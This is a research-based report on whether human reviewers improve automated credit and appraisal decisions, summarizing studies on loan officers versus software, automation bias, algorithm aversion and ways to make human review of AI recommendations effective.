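Appraisers can be swayed by the contract price, a weakness that the models can avoid. US appraisal standards require appraisers to analyze the purchase contract when one is available, so they usually know the agreed price before they form their own opinion. Most appraisals for home purchases come in at or just above that price. This is partly because buyers and sellers often agree on a fair price, but an appraiser who knows the price is $260,000 can also choose comparable sales that support it. Appraisers also know that if they report a low value, the buyer may lose the house and the loan officer may lose a commission. A model that isn't given the contract price is a more independent check, though it won't detect water damage in the basement.

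Human appraisals and automated valuations both have racial gaps. Freddie Mac's researchers reported in 2021 that appraisals fell below the contract price more often in mostly Black and mostly Latino neighborhoods than in mostly white ones. A low appraisal can force a buyer to find more cash or give up the purchase. An automated model doesn't use the owner's appearance or family photographs, but it is trained on past sales. If discrimination has held down prices in a neighborhood, the model will reproduce those prices. Its errors also tend to be larger, relative to price, where homes are cheap, vary in condition or seldom sell.

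Before Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac waives an appraisal, the company's software typically checks whether the price or value the lender submitted looks reasonable against its own data. A waiver saves the buyer several hundred dollars and perhaps a week or more. But the contract price stands unless it differs greatly from the software's estimate, so waivers can tend to confirm that price, as appraisals do. Nobody working for the lender may have seen the inside of the house. A waiver also removes the appraiser, who would have been the person in the loop for the value. A person is then at most on the loop, if somebody monitors the software and can stop it from offering waivers where it performs badly.

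Six US agencies adopted a rule on automated valuations in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. Companies that use these models for mortgage decisions on a borrower's main home must have controls that

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates;
- protect against the manipulation of data;
- avoid conflicts of interest;
- test and review random samples;
- comply with laws against discrimination.

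The rule covers decisions to waive an appraisal, but not an appraiser's own use of a model. It sets no maximum error, so each company decides how accurate a model must be.

If 95 percent of the company's valuations are in cities and suburbs, a random sample of 200 will include only about 10 rural homes. The model could be off by 25 percent on all 10 and still have an excellent median error, so the company needs a separate, larger sample from the places where homes rarely sell.

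## Do loan officers improve on an AI's decisions?

Software has mostly outperformed loan officers in direct comparisons. When researchers gave officers the software's recommendations and let them change them, the changes sometimes improved the decisions, usually by a small amount and under particular conditions.

### Underwriters against software

The cleanest comparison comes from car loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large US auto lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters. The lender randomly assigned each application from its roughly 4,000 dealerships to either software or a person for a decision. Of the approximately 2 million applications assigned this way, 140,000 became loans.

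The software's loans were, in relative terms, 10.2 percent more profitable than the underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8 percent less often. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) gave the underlying figures in conference slides. The underwriters' loans had a profitability of 26.4 percent, and the software's were 2.7 percentage points more profitable. The software's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies that nearly a quarter of the underwriters' loans defaulted.

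In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The software did better on risky loans and on complex ones, meaning those whose outcome was hard to predict from the recorded data. In the slides, its profitability advantage was 4.1 points among borrowers in the lowest quarter of credit scores and 1.9 points among those in the highest. These results cast doubt on the practice of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to a person.

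The underwriters' pay may explain part of the gap. According to Indarte's (2021) discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, lenders bid against each other for these loans, and the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract plus a quarterly payment tied to their loans' performance. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate if a loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. An underwriter could therefore make a risky borrower a much more attractive offer at 124 percent than at 126.

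The underwriters' loans bunched just under the line, and the borrowers there had unusually low credit scores, high debts and more past bankruptcies. After three years, the software's loans just under the line had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. Indarte asks whether complex loans were also the easiest to manipulate. If they were, the underwriters did poorly on complex loans partly because of how the lender paid them, and the lender could have improved their results by changing their pay.

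The profit figures cover only the applications that became loans, about 7 percent of the total. The software charged about 0.44 points more interest, which may have lost it some borrowers, so a higher profit per loan doesn't guarantee a higher total profit. The underwriters had the lender's guidelines on how to value facts such as a credit score or an income, but they didn't have the software's recommendation. The experiment measures what happened when software replaced the underwriters, who might have done better if they had seen its recommendation.

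Khoei finds in *When Models Fail* that auto lenders differ widely in how much they automate, and that a single lender may automate some of its underwriting and leave the rest to people.

### What officers do with the facts they have

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) offers a reason why people struggle with complex files. Liu had all the recorded facts that officers at a Chinese small-business lender used, and could separate the part of each decision that those facts explained from the part that came from soft information. According to the summary in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the officers used fewer facts than a machine learning model did, combined them in simple ways and relied heavily on the most conspicuous ones. For example, an officer might count a large debt against every business equally, although it is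 more dangerous for one whose sales are falling. The 2020 version of Liu's paper reports that the model processed the recorded facts substantially better than the officers did.

The conspicuous facts were still useful because officers treated them as red flags that showed where to look for soft information. A sudden drop in a shop's deposits may be a good reason to call the owner, even if it doesn't justify refusing the loan. Liu's results therefore suggest that officers should ask the questions and leave the software to weigh the information.

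Software can also learn to imitate an officer's judgment. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes commercial lending in which a scorecard gives each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager then sets the final one, sometimes several steps away. A model predicted the final rating with more than 95 percent accuracy. A bank that can predict its managers' ratings has less reason to pay managers to set them. But accuracy here means agreement with the managers, so a perfect model would repeat any mistakes they made. The managers also used less discretion over time, either because the scorecard had improved or because they had come to depend on it.

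Some early evidence supported using loan officers. In the World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014), an economist argued that the loan officers in one study were valuable despite their biases, even though the lender had an automated model that used more than 700 data points about each borrower.

### Letting people adjust the recommendation

A supplier that ships goods today and lets the customer pay next month is making a loan, known as trade credit. Costello, Down and Mehta (*Machine + Man*, 2019) ran an experiment with 428 such suppliers on Credit2B, a platform that scores their customers. Its neural network predicts late payment and recommends a credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering that limit, and asked them to use their expertise and private information.

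Suppliers without the slider could still lend more or less than the platform recommended. But departures from the recommendation grew 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider, so the slider changed their behavior. Those suppliers raised some limits and cut others, and the increases were much larger on average than the cuts.

Their customers then paid more promptly, and the customers' credit scores improved, compared with the other group's. The payments are better evidence than the scores, which are only predictions. The improvement in risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor a social media account. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. The platform apparently had enough public information about these firms to make the supplier's own knowledge redundant.

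Where suppliers competed hard for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but also got more future orders. These overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because the model only predicted late payment, and a supplier may accept some late payments in exchange for more sales.

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, doubts that private knowledge explains the results. The additional adjustments were concentrated on newer clients, whom the suppliers had had little time to get to know, and appeared larger for public companies than for private ones. Sutherland considers whether the slider worked by making the credit limit more salient, which may have led suppliers to stop and consider a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted without much thought. If so, a lender might get the same benefit from a simple prompt, and shouldn't expect a larger benefit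 from officers who have known their borrowers for years.

The random assignment is fairly convincing evidence that the slider itself improved payments, whatever the mechanism. Costello and colleagues caution that their experiment was short and that trade credit is a special kind of loan. It usually lasts weeks and carries no explicit interest rate, so a supplier has much less to decide than a mortgage underwriter.

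### A lender that brought its officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, when software began making them alone. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers to work with the software. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 percent, so it could no longer charge the riskiest borrowers enough to cover expected losses. It also wanted to reach a broader range of customers, for whom soft information was likely to matter more.

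The company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who collected the application. An officer makes the final decision on every loan, so the oversight is human-in-the-loop.

Chen and colleagues analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and estimated what each would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with 12,109 on the AI's terms. The gain averaged only 0.209 percent of what each borrower drew, which suggests that officers did best on larger loans. The officers reduced the profit on about 43 percent of loans.

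The officers' contribution varied with the circumstances. The table compares loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution, per 100,000 yuan borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +370 |
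| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer approved it at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer approved it around a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Employee handling the application worked in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
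| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Borrower also owed money to other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |

Officers did better when they had learned something that the AI probably couldn't find in its data. For example, one officer discovered that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. Profits were lower when the officer and borrower came from the same province, probably because favoritism outweighed any benefit from local knowledge.

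The loss was largest for borrowers who owed money elsewhere. Officers must combine many figures to assess these files, a task the car underwriters also did badly. Chen and colleagues interpret this result and the requests for documents as signs that officers distrusted the AI too much. The requests are weak evidence of that, because an officer may also ask for a new copy of a bank statement if she suspects the first was forged.

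In July 2024 the company began to judge officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. What officers learned about family support and business prospects then became more valuable, and the losses linked to remote areas and shared origins shrank. But officers lost more than before when they were behind their colleagues, tired, or dealing with borrowers who had other debts. The new pay policy may not have caused all of these changes, because at about the same time the company separated the officers from the department that recruits borrowers, which could also have made them more careful.

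### What the Chinese profit figures assume

If the estimated gain per loan is right, an officer who approved the average of 792 loans a year would earn the company about 830,000 yuan more than the AI would. That is probably several times the cost of employing her. But the company never lent on the AI's terms, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with one loan. The AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company earned 5,933 yuan. They assume the borrower would have drawn half as much under the AI's limit, because that limit was half as high. A loan of 50,000 would have earned 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with a gain of 2,442.

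However, the AI's limit would have let this borrower draw the full 100,000. The company would then have earned about 6,982 at the AI's higher rate, so the officer's decision would have cost it 1,049. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowers with higher limits generally draw more. When they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount if the AI's limit allowed it, their findings became much weaker. Only two of the five signs of soft information still predicted a larger gain, although shared origins, remote areas and pressure to catch up with colleagues still predicted losses.

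The officers' higher profit also came partly from lending more. The limits they set were on average 27 percent above the AI's, but profit was only 9 percent higher. If the company could have lent the difference to other customers on the AI's terms, it might have earned more. However, the estimate errs in the AI's favor by assuming that every borrower would have accepted its terms. The AI's interest rates were higher, so some borrowers would presumably have gone to a competitor.

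In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects most to how the paper treats defaults. If an officer doubles the loan that the AI recommended and the borrower defaults, the estimate assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the smaller loan, which he might have repaid. This makes the officer's worst decisions look less harmful than they were.

The AI recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans in the sample. For these loans, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the average interest rate, but they calculate repayment from the actual borrower's record. The AI's estimated profit therefore falls when a borrower it would have turned away defaults.

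The practical effect may be modest, since the company eventually recovered the principal on nearly all its loans, using methods that included contacting borrowers' relatives and business associates. Most of the findings also held among borrowers who never fell ten days behind.

The figures also leave out everyone the officers refused, because privacy rules prevented the company from keeping those applicants' records. The omission matters only where an officer refused someone the AI had approved, because when both refused, the officer changed nothing. Each wrong rejection would have cost the company the profit on a good loan. If that profit were 12,109 yuan, the average on the AI's terms, about nine wrong rejections for every 100 approved loans would cancel the officers' whole gain. If the refused applicants would have defaulted, the officers did better than estimated.

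The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse applicants whom the AI has approved. Liu suggests reporting the actual rate, and would worry little if it were below 5 percent but much more if it were 20 or 30 percent.

For a related reason, the results on soft information are probably too favorable. An officer who hears that a borrower's son will help with the payments may approve the loan, which then enters the data. If she hears instead that the son is deep in debt, she may refuse, and nobody learns whether she was right. The data therefore contain mostly good news that convinced an officer to lend. The losses from personal ties may be understated, since the less lenient officers turned away some of the same marginal applicants.

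### When disagreement helps

Officers who override the software need to know when it is likely to be wrong. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. Evaluators had either limited or rich information, and some in each group also saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, and the size of the improvement varied by condition.

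In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse. The useful overrides tended to occur when the algorithm's reasons conflicted, which the researchers call self-contradiction. For instance, it might recommend refusing a street vendor a loan while listing her steady deposits and on-time repayments among the main factors. Evaluators who noticed the conflict were more likely to disagree with the algorithm and to be right.

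Showing evaluators the reasons hardly increased overrides but made them more selective. By contrast, *The Power of Disagreement* reports that differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions increased disagreement without improving the joint decisions. An officer is therefore unlikely to help by overriding the software just because she would have weighed the facts differently. According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrong rejections without significantly increasing wrong approvals.

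In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company, varying how much information its evaluators received and whether the software's decisions came with an explanation. Evaluators improved on the software only when they had both a large volume of information and an explanation, which significantly reduced the default rate compared with the software alone.

According to the researchers, the combination made people think again. An evaluator who sees an unexpected fact in the software's explanation may connect it with something in the file that she had ignored. For example, the software might give great weight to a borrower's recent change of address. An evaluator with only a short summary can't do much with this, but one with the full file might notice that the borrower also changed jobs that month and now earns more.

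Lu and Zhang advise lenders to let the software handle borderline cases and to give people the cases whose facts don't form a consistent pattern. A lender that refers only the files nearest its break-even point for human review would miss some of these inconsistent files, because their scores can be far from that point. It could keep referring the borderline files and also refer the inconsistent ones.

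These experiments support each other less than they seem to, because Lu and Zhang worked on both. There is also some evidence that people undervalue explanations that would complement their private information and make their decisions more accurate. It comes from experiments in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), in which participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of default. If a lender makes explanations optional, its officers may not open them.

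### Second opinions at LendingClub

In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied human changes to interest rates, using records from 2007 to 2020 from the online lender LendingClub. LendingClub's software set a rate for each borrower, and the platform sent some borrowers, including some it picked at random, to a person for verification. The researchers compared borrowers a person had checked with unchecked borrowers who had identical recorded credit profiles.

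Borrowers who went through verification ended up with significantly higher rates. The amount reviewers added to the software's rate also helped predict who would default, beyond what the software's rate predicted. A higher rate can itself cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from the reviewers' ability to foresee defaults, and concluded that this ability explained most of the relationship between the added amount and default.

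They believe that reviewers had the same information as the software and interpreted it differently. That would be surprising, given how poorly officers handled hard information in Liu's study. Verification might instead have revealed new information, such as an income that the borrower's documents didn't support. If the comparison included borrowers whom the platform checked because something looked wrong, those borrowers may also have been riskier in ways that their credit profiles didn't capture.

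Woo and colleagues also suggest that reviewers raised some rates as a precaution, perhaps because they feared being blamed for a loss. If so, their changes could predict default on average and still overcharge many borrowers who would have repaid. Better predictions of default also don't show that the reviews earned more than they cost.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Loans | What people did | Result | Main reason for doubt |
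|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | 140,000 US car loans | Decided without the software | Software earned 10.2% more and had 6.8% fewer defaults | Pay per contract may have distorted the underwriters' decisions |
| Liu | Small-business loans in China | Decided without a model | A model handled hard information better | The lender did not use the model for its decisions |
| Costello and colleagues | Trade credit from 428 suppliers | Adjusted recommended limits | Lower risk, but only for very opaque private firms | The slider may just have drawn attention to the limit |
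| Chen and colleagues | 18,490 small-business loans in China | Interviewed borrowers and made the final decision | Small average gain; lower profit on 43% of loans | The AI's profits are estimates, and refused applicants are missing |
| Wang and colleagues | Loan applications in a field experiment | Decided with the algorithm, sometimes seeing its reasons | Better than people or algorithm alone | The gains depended on a small number of cases |
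| Lu and Zhang | Very small loans in Asia | Reviewed cases with more information, explanations or both | Fewer defaults only with both | Very small loans may say little about larger ones |
| Woo and colleagues | LendingClub loans, 2007 to 2020 | Checked borrowers after software had set a rate | Human changes to the rate predicted default | Verification may have uncovered new facts |

The chance to learn something new about a borrower seems to matter most. The car underwriters applied guidelines to facts such as credit scores and incomes, which software can weigh at least as well, whereas the Chinese officers could question a borrower for half an hour. Among Costello's suppliers, discretion reduced risk only for the firms on which the platform could find the least information. Indarte likewise wondered whether software would do worse on small-business loans, where soft information matters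 more than it does for car loans.

People have less to correct when the model is better. The suppliers in Costello's study did not improve on the model for private firms with social media accounts, and the Chinese officers improved only a little, on average, on an AI with 20,000 variables. LendingClub's reviewers may have found it easier to improve on the model, since the company's records go back to 2007. A lender should therefore measure its officers' contribution again after it improves its model.

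All of these results could also soon be out of date, because the software in these studies scored recorded data and couldn't interview borrowers, as newer AI agents can. A registered trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, is designed to give randomly chosen loan officers at a bank an assistant that the researchers build by training general AI models on the bank's past lending. The trial should provide more relevant evidence on how officers work with recent AI, but not on what they could add after an AI agent has interviewed the borrower.

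Incentives complicate nearly every comparison between people and software. The car underwriters earned money for each contract, and the Chinese company displayed its officers' progress on a large screen to make them compete. When people do worse than software in these conditions, the lender can't easily tell whether they misjudged the risk or responded sensibly to what it rewarded. It should try fixing the incentives before concluding that its officers have poor judgment, although the Chinese company's experience suggests that better incentives won't prevent tiredness or distrust of the software.

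The researchers also measured success differently. An officer who approves larger loans may raise both profits and defaults, so she could score well in Chen's study and poorly in one that counted only defaults.

### How little of this concerns mortgages

None of these studies tested whether mortgage underwriters improve on Desktop Underwriter or a similar system. The mortgage research mostly concerns what happened when lenders adopted such systems or when the systems' rules changed.

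*Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) uses a difference between the two main automated underwriting systems of the mid-1990s. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules, while early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter only automated its existing manual rules. After lenders adopted Loan Prospector, they made 17 percent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income. According to one report from the period, Loan Prospector accepted borrowers whose debt payments took up to 72 percent of their monthly income, while the manual guidelines typically required less than 36 percent. Automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about two days, so the new rules changed lending far more than the faster processing did.

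The additional lending also pushed up house prices, and prices in different places began to move together more closely as lenders adopted the same standards. Loan-by-loan comparisons don't measure these effects, which are a possible drawback of automation. An overly generous underwriter's mistakes affect the borrowers she sees, but an error in Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system can affect borrowers across the country, because the two systems together handled about two thirds of new US mortgages in 2023.

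*Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024) examines a change that lifted restrictions on the automated evaluation of some mortgage applicants. More people got mortgages, with no noticeable effect on credit risk. This is encouraging for automated evaluation, but like the research on the 1990s, the study compares lending rules and doesn't track applications on which an underwriter disagreed with the system.

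The results from other loans may not carry over to mortgages. A mortgage underwriter usually works from documents without interviewing the applicant, so she has fewer chances to learn the kind of information that helped the Chinese officers. She is more like LendingClub's reviewers, who seem to have been useful but cautious. Borrowers also treat mortgages differently from other loans. Indarte points out that people can sleep in their car and need it to get to work, so a borrower in trouble may pay the car loan before the mortgage.

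A large mortgage lender could adapt Costello's design by giving a random half of its underwriters more freedom to depart from the system's recommendation, within the rules of whoever buys or insures the loans. It could then compare how the two groups' loans perform. Most defaults would take years to appear, but payments missed in the first year would give an early sign.

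## Why do reviewers miss the AI's errors, and what helps?

An underwriter who could improve on the software's decisions adds nothing if she approves them without reviewing them. The tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough is called automation bias. The same reviewers can also show the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a good model's advice, often because they have seen it make a mistake.

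### How a review becomes a formality

Only the hospital technician's bank statements would show that the AI had recorded a one-time housing payment as a monthly one. If the underwriter has 24 files to finish that day and the debt ratio on her screen looks plausible, she probably won't open the statements.

Rare mistakes also make checking feel pointless. If the AI misreads 1 file in 100, an underwriter who reviews 24 files a day and catches every error will find one about every four days. Psychologists have found that people searching luggage images miss a larger share of the weapons when weapons are rare. An underwriter may likewise miss a larger share of the AI's mistakes as the AI improves.

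The work is also dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

A score can influence the underwriter before she forms her own opinion, an effect called anchoring. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen measure a score's influence by how far people's estimates move toward it. If an underwriter would have put the technician's default probability at 6 percent, sees a score of 12 and settles on 10, her estimate has moved two thirds of the way. That may be wise if the score is accurate. But if she starts from 12 and looks for reasons to agree, the lender doesn't get an independent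 second opinion.

Finally, overriding the software is riskier for the underwriter than agreeing with it. Suppose she approves 100 applicants whom the software would have refused, and 6 of them default. If the lender breaks even at a 10 percent default rate, it has made money, but she is now on record as having approved six bad loans. If she had agreed with the software, the lender would have refused 94 people who would have repaid, and nobody would have known. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), from Berlin's Humboldt Institute (HIIG), points out that bank employees who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. Its evidence comes from interviews, so it can't show how often this happens.

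### When people distrust a good model

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) cites two papers by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on algorithm aversion. In the first, from 2015, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had seen it outperform a human. In the second, from 2018, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly. A lender whose underwriters ignore the software might therefore let them change a recommended loan amount within narrow limits.

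The largest experiment on professionals who make such decisions comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Members of the public had already played the applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a loan worth €4.30, which then tripled in value, and decided how much to give back. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. In the hiring version, their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved.

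About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from an AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI had graded each trait, so participants with the biased AI could see that it gave men a plus for their gender and women a minus.

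The professionals mostly ignored both the fair AI and the discriminatory one, and were no more likely to follow the fair one. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

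Even this weak influence changed who got the money or the job. Professionals who decided alone favored women. Those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the discriminatory AI favored men. A manager who looked only at override rates would have thought these professionals very independent, but they still passed on some of the AI's discrimination.

The European Commission's summary of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people choosing between strangers based on six facts, but it is weaker evidence about an underwriter who can read bank statements and call the applicant. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when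 to override the AI.

### Does a better AI make people careless?

In Dell'Acqua's theory, people check an AI only when they think it's likely enough to be wrong. Suppose checking a job application takes a recruiter effort equal to 10 percent of what she gains from a correct decision. She will check only if the AI's chance of error is above 10 percent. If checking always reveals the truth, she makes no mistakes with an AI that is wrong 20 percent of the time, because she checks every application, but five mistakes per 100 applications with an AI that is wrong 5 percent of the time, because she checks none.

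To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick applicants with strong math skills from 44 résumés each. The résumés described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three AIs. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The table gives estimates for the last 32 résumés, after a practice period.

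| AI's accuracy by itself | Share of its advice recruiters followed | Time per résumé | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters spent much less time on each résumé with the 85 percent AI than with the 75 percent AI. But those with the 85 percent AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the worse AI may have made people work harder.

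Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may sometimes get better decisions by giving its employees a worse AI, but the evidence is thin. The two groups' accuracy differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap was larger when Dell'Acqua also counted recruiters' confidence in each answer, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

The table also shows that the 85 percent AI would have done much better alone than with a recruiter making the final decision. Recruiters rejected about a quarter of its advice, and they were usually wrong to do so. Some even overruled the AI that was always right, although they had been told in the instructions that it was correct more than 99 percent of the time. These recruiters were overconfident rather than inattentive, and a worse AI would not fix that. A lender should buy the better model, and then check whether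 its underwriters have started to spend less time on each file.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with an AI to people alone and to the AI alone, and measures each difference in standard deviations so that results from very different tasks can be compared.

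On average, people did better with an AI than without one, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

In one of these experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. On a bird identification task in the same experiment, people were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

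This is discouraging for lending, where software has mostly outperformed loan officers. But the results varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks probably resembled a loan interview, where an officer can learn things from the applicant that aren't in the software's data. The more recent field experiment on loans that ASU News describes is an exception, since people and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

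In more than 95 percent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance. A lender could try this by having an officer find out why the technician missed her payments and letting the software decide how much that matters.

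### What a real review requires

Faas and colleagues list four things that a person needs in order to oversee an AI effectively:

- the power to change the outcome;
- enough knowledge to recognize a problem;
- control over her own actions, which she may lack if she is exhausted;
- the motivation to do the job properly.

German banks provide all four to some of their staff, such as the risk analysts who decide the unclear "yellow" files. According to *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe*, a Humboldt Institute report for practitioners (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), an analyst typically makes only one or two decisions a day. She sees everything the bank knows about the applicant and is free to disregard the automated rating.

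The analyst has the authority, the time and the file, but she usually doesn't meet the applicant. The front-desk adviser does, but he can usually only add a recommendation to a yellow file, which the analyst may ignore.

One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as an applicant with no income. The adviser could understand the situation in a minute of conversation, but to act on it he had to realize that the case needed special handling and get it to someone who could decide it. A bank could make this easier with a standard way for advisers to send an analyst any red file that has an explanation the software can't process.

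People with the authority to decide can still judge badly. The same adviser said that credit departments sometimes turned down a sound customer because another borrower in the same industry had once defaulted. An analyst who had to write down her reason and explain why it applied to this customer might notice how weak it was.

Züger and colleagues recommend teaching staff how the system works, because some employees thought their bank's fixed rules were AI. They also recommend having one person oversee the whole process. They interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. Their recommendations are sensible, but they did not measure whether analysts with more time or training made better decisions.

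They are also expensive. If 20 minutes of review costs $60, half a working day costs $720, more than twice what even a perfect reviewer added per file at a score of 12 percent. That may be reasonable for the largest loans in the German study, which covered amounts up to about €1 million, but not for a $5,000 loan.

### Judging before seeing the score

Green and Chen ran the best test of several remedies. They recruited 732 Americans online, and each estimated the probability of default on 40 real loans from LendingClub. Each answer scored 1 minus the squared error, so an estimate of 20 percent scored 0.96 if the borrower repaid and 0.36 if the borrower defaulted.

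| What people did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Estimated without a model | 0.757 |
| Saw the model's prediction first | 0.802 |
| Made an estimate, saw the prediction, then could revise | 0.813 |
| Saw the prediction first, then learned how each loan turned out | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

People who estimated each loan's risk before seeing the model's prediction did slightly better than people who saw the prediction from the start. But about three quarters of their advantage over people without a model was already present in their first estimates, apparently because they had learned from the model's predictions on earlier loans. An experienced underwriter has less to learn in this way, so she might benefit less.

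No group did as well as the model alone, which is unsurprising because participants were not loan officers and had only the seven facts that the model used. Participants also couldn't tell how well they were doing, which is more worrying. More confident people did no better in any group, and among those who judged first, they did slightly worse. A lender therefore shouldn't accept an override just because the underwriter feels sure.

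Having the underwriter judge first is easy to introduce, since the software only has to hide its score until she has entered her own estimate. It works less well if she reviews only referred files, because she already knows that their scores are near the cutoff. The lender could mix in some files with scores far from the cutoff, but she would have to review those too. Hiding the score might also reduce risk aversion. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a later talk by Chen, reports that risk scores made participants in the experiments more risk-averse, which in lending could mean more wrong rejections.

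### Showing reasons

In experiments, explanations of the AI's output have not clearly helped reviewers. Green and Chen gave one group a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the model's prediction, but that group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across a much larger collection of experiments. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the discriminatory AI still influenced people who could see that it was marking women down.

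Explanations helped in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where only the people who saw them relied more on the model when its predictions were better. They had the opposite effect when the task was to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. Since the microloan evaluators in Asia needed full information as well as explanations, a lender that shows the model's reasons should probably show them next to the bank statements so the underwriter can compare the two.

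### Feedback and blame

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews wanted to know whether their decisions had been right, but Green and Chen found that immediate feedback made people's predictions worse. After learning how the first loan had turned out, people became almost three times as likely to predict a zero percent chance of default. They seem to have started guessing whether each borrower would default instead of estimating a probability, even though a 12 percent estimate of default isn't wrong just because the borrower repays.

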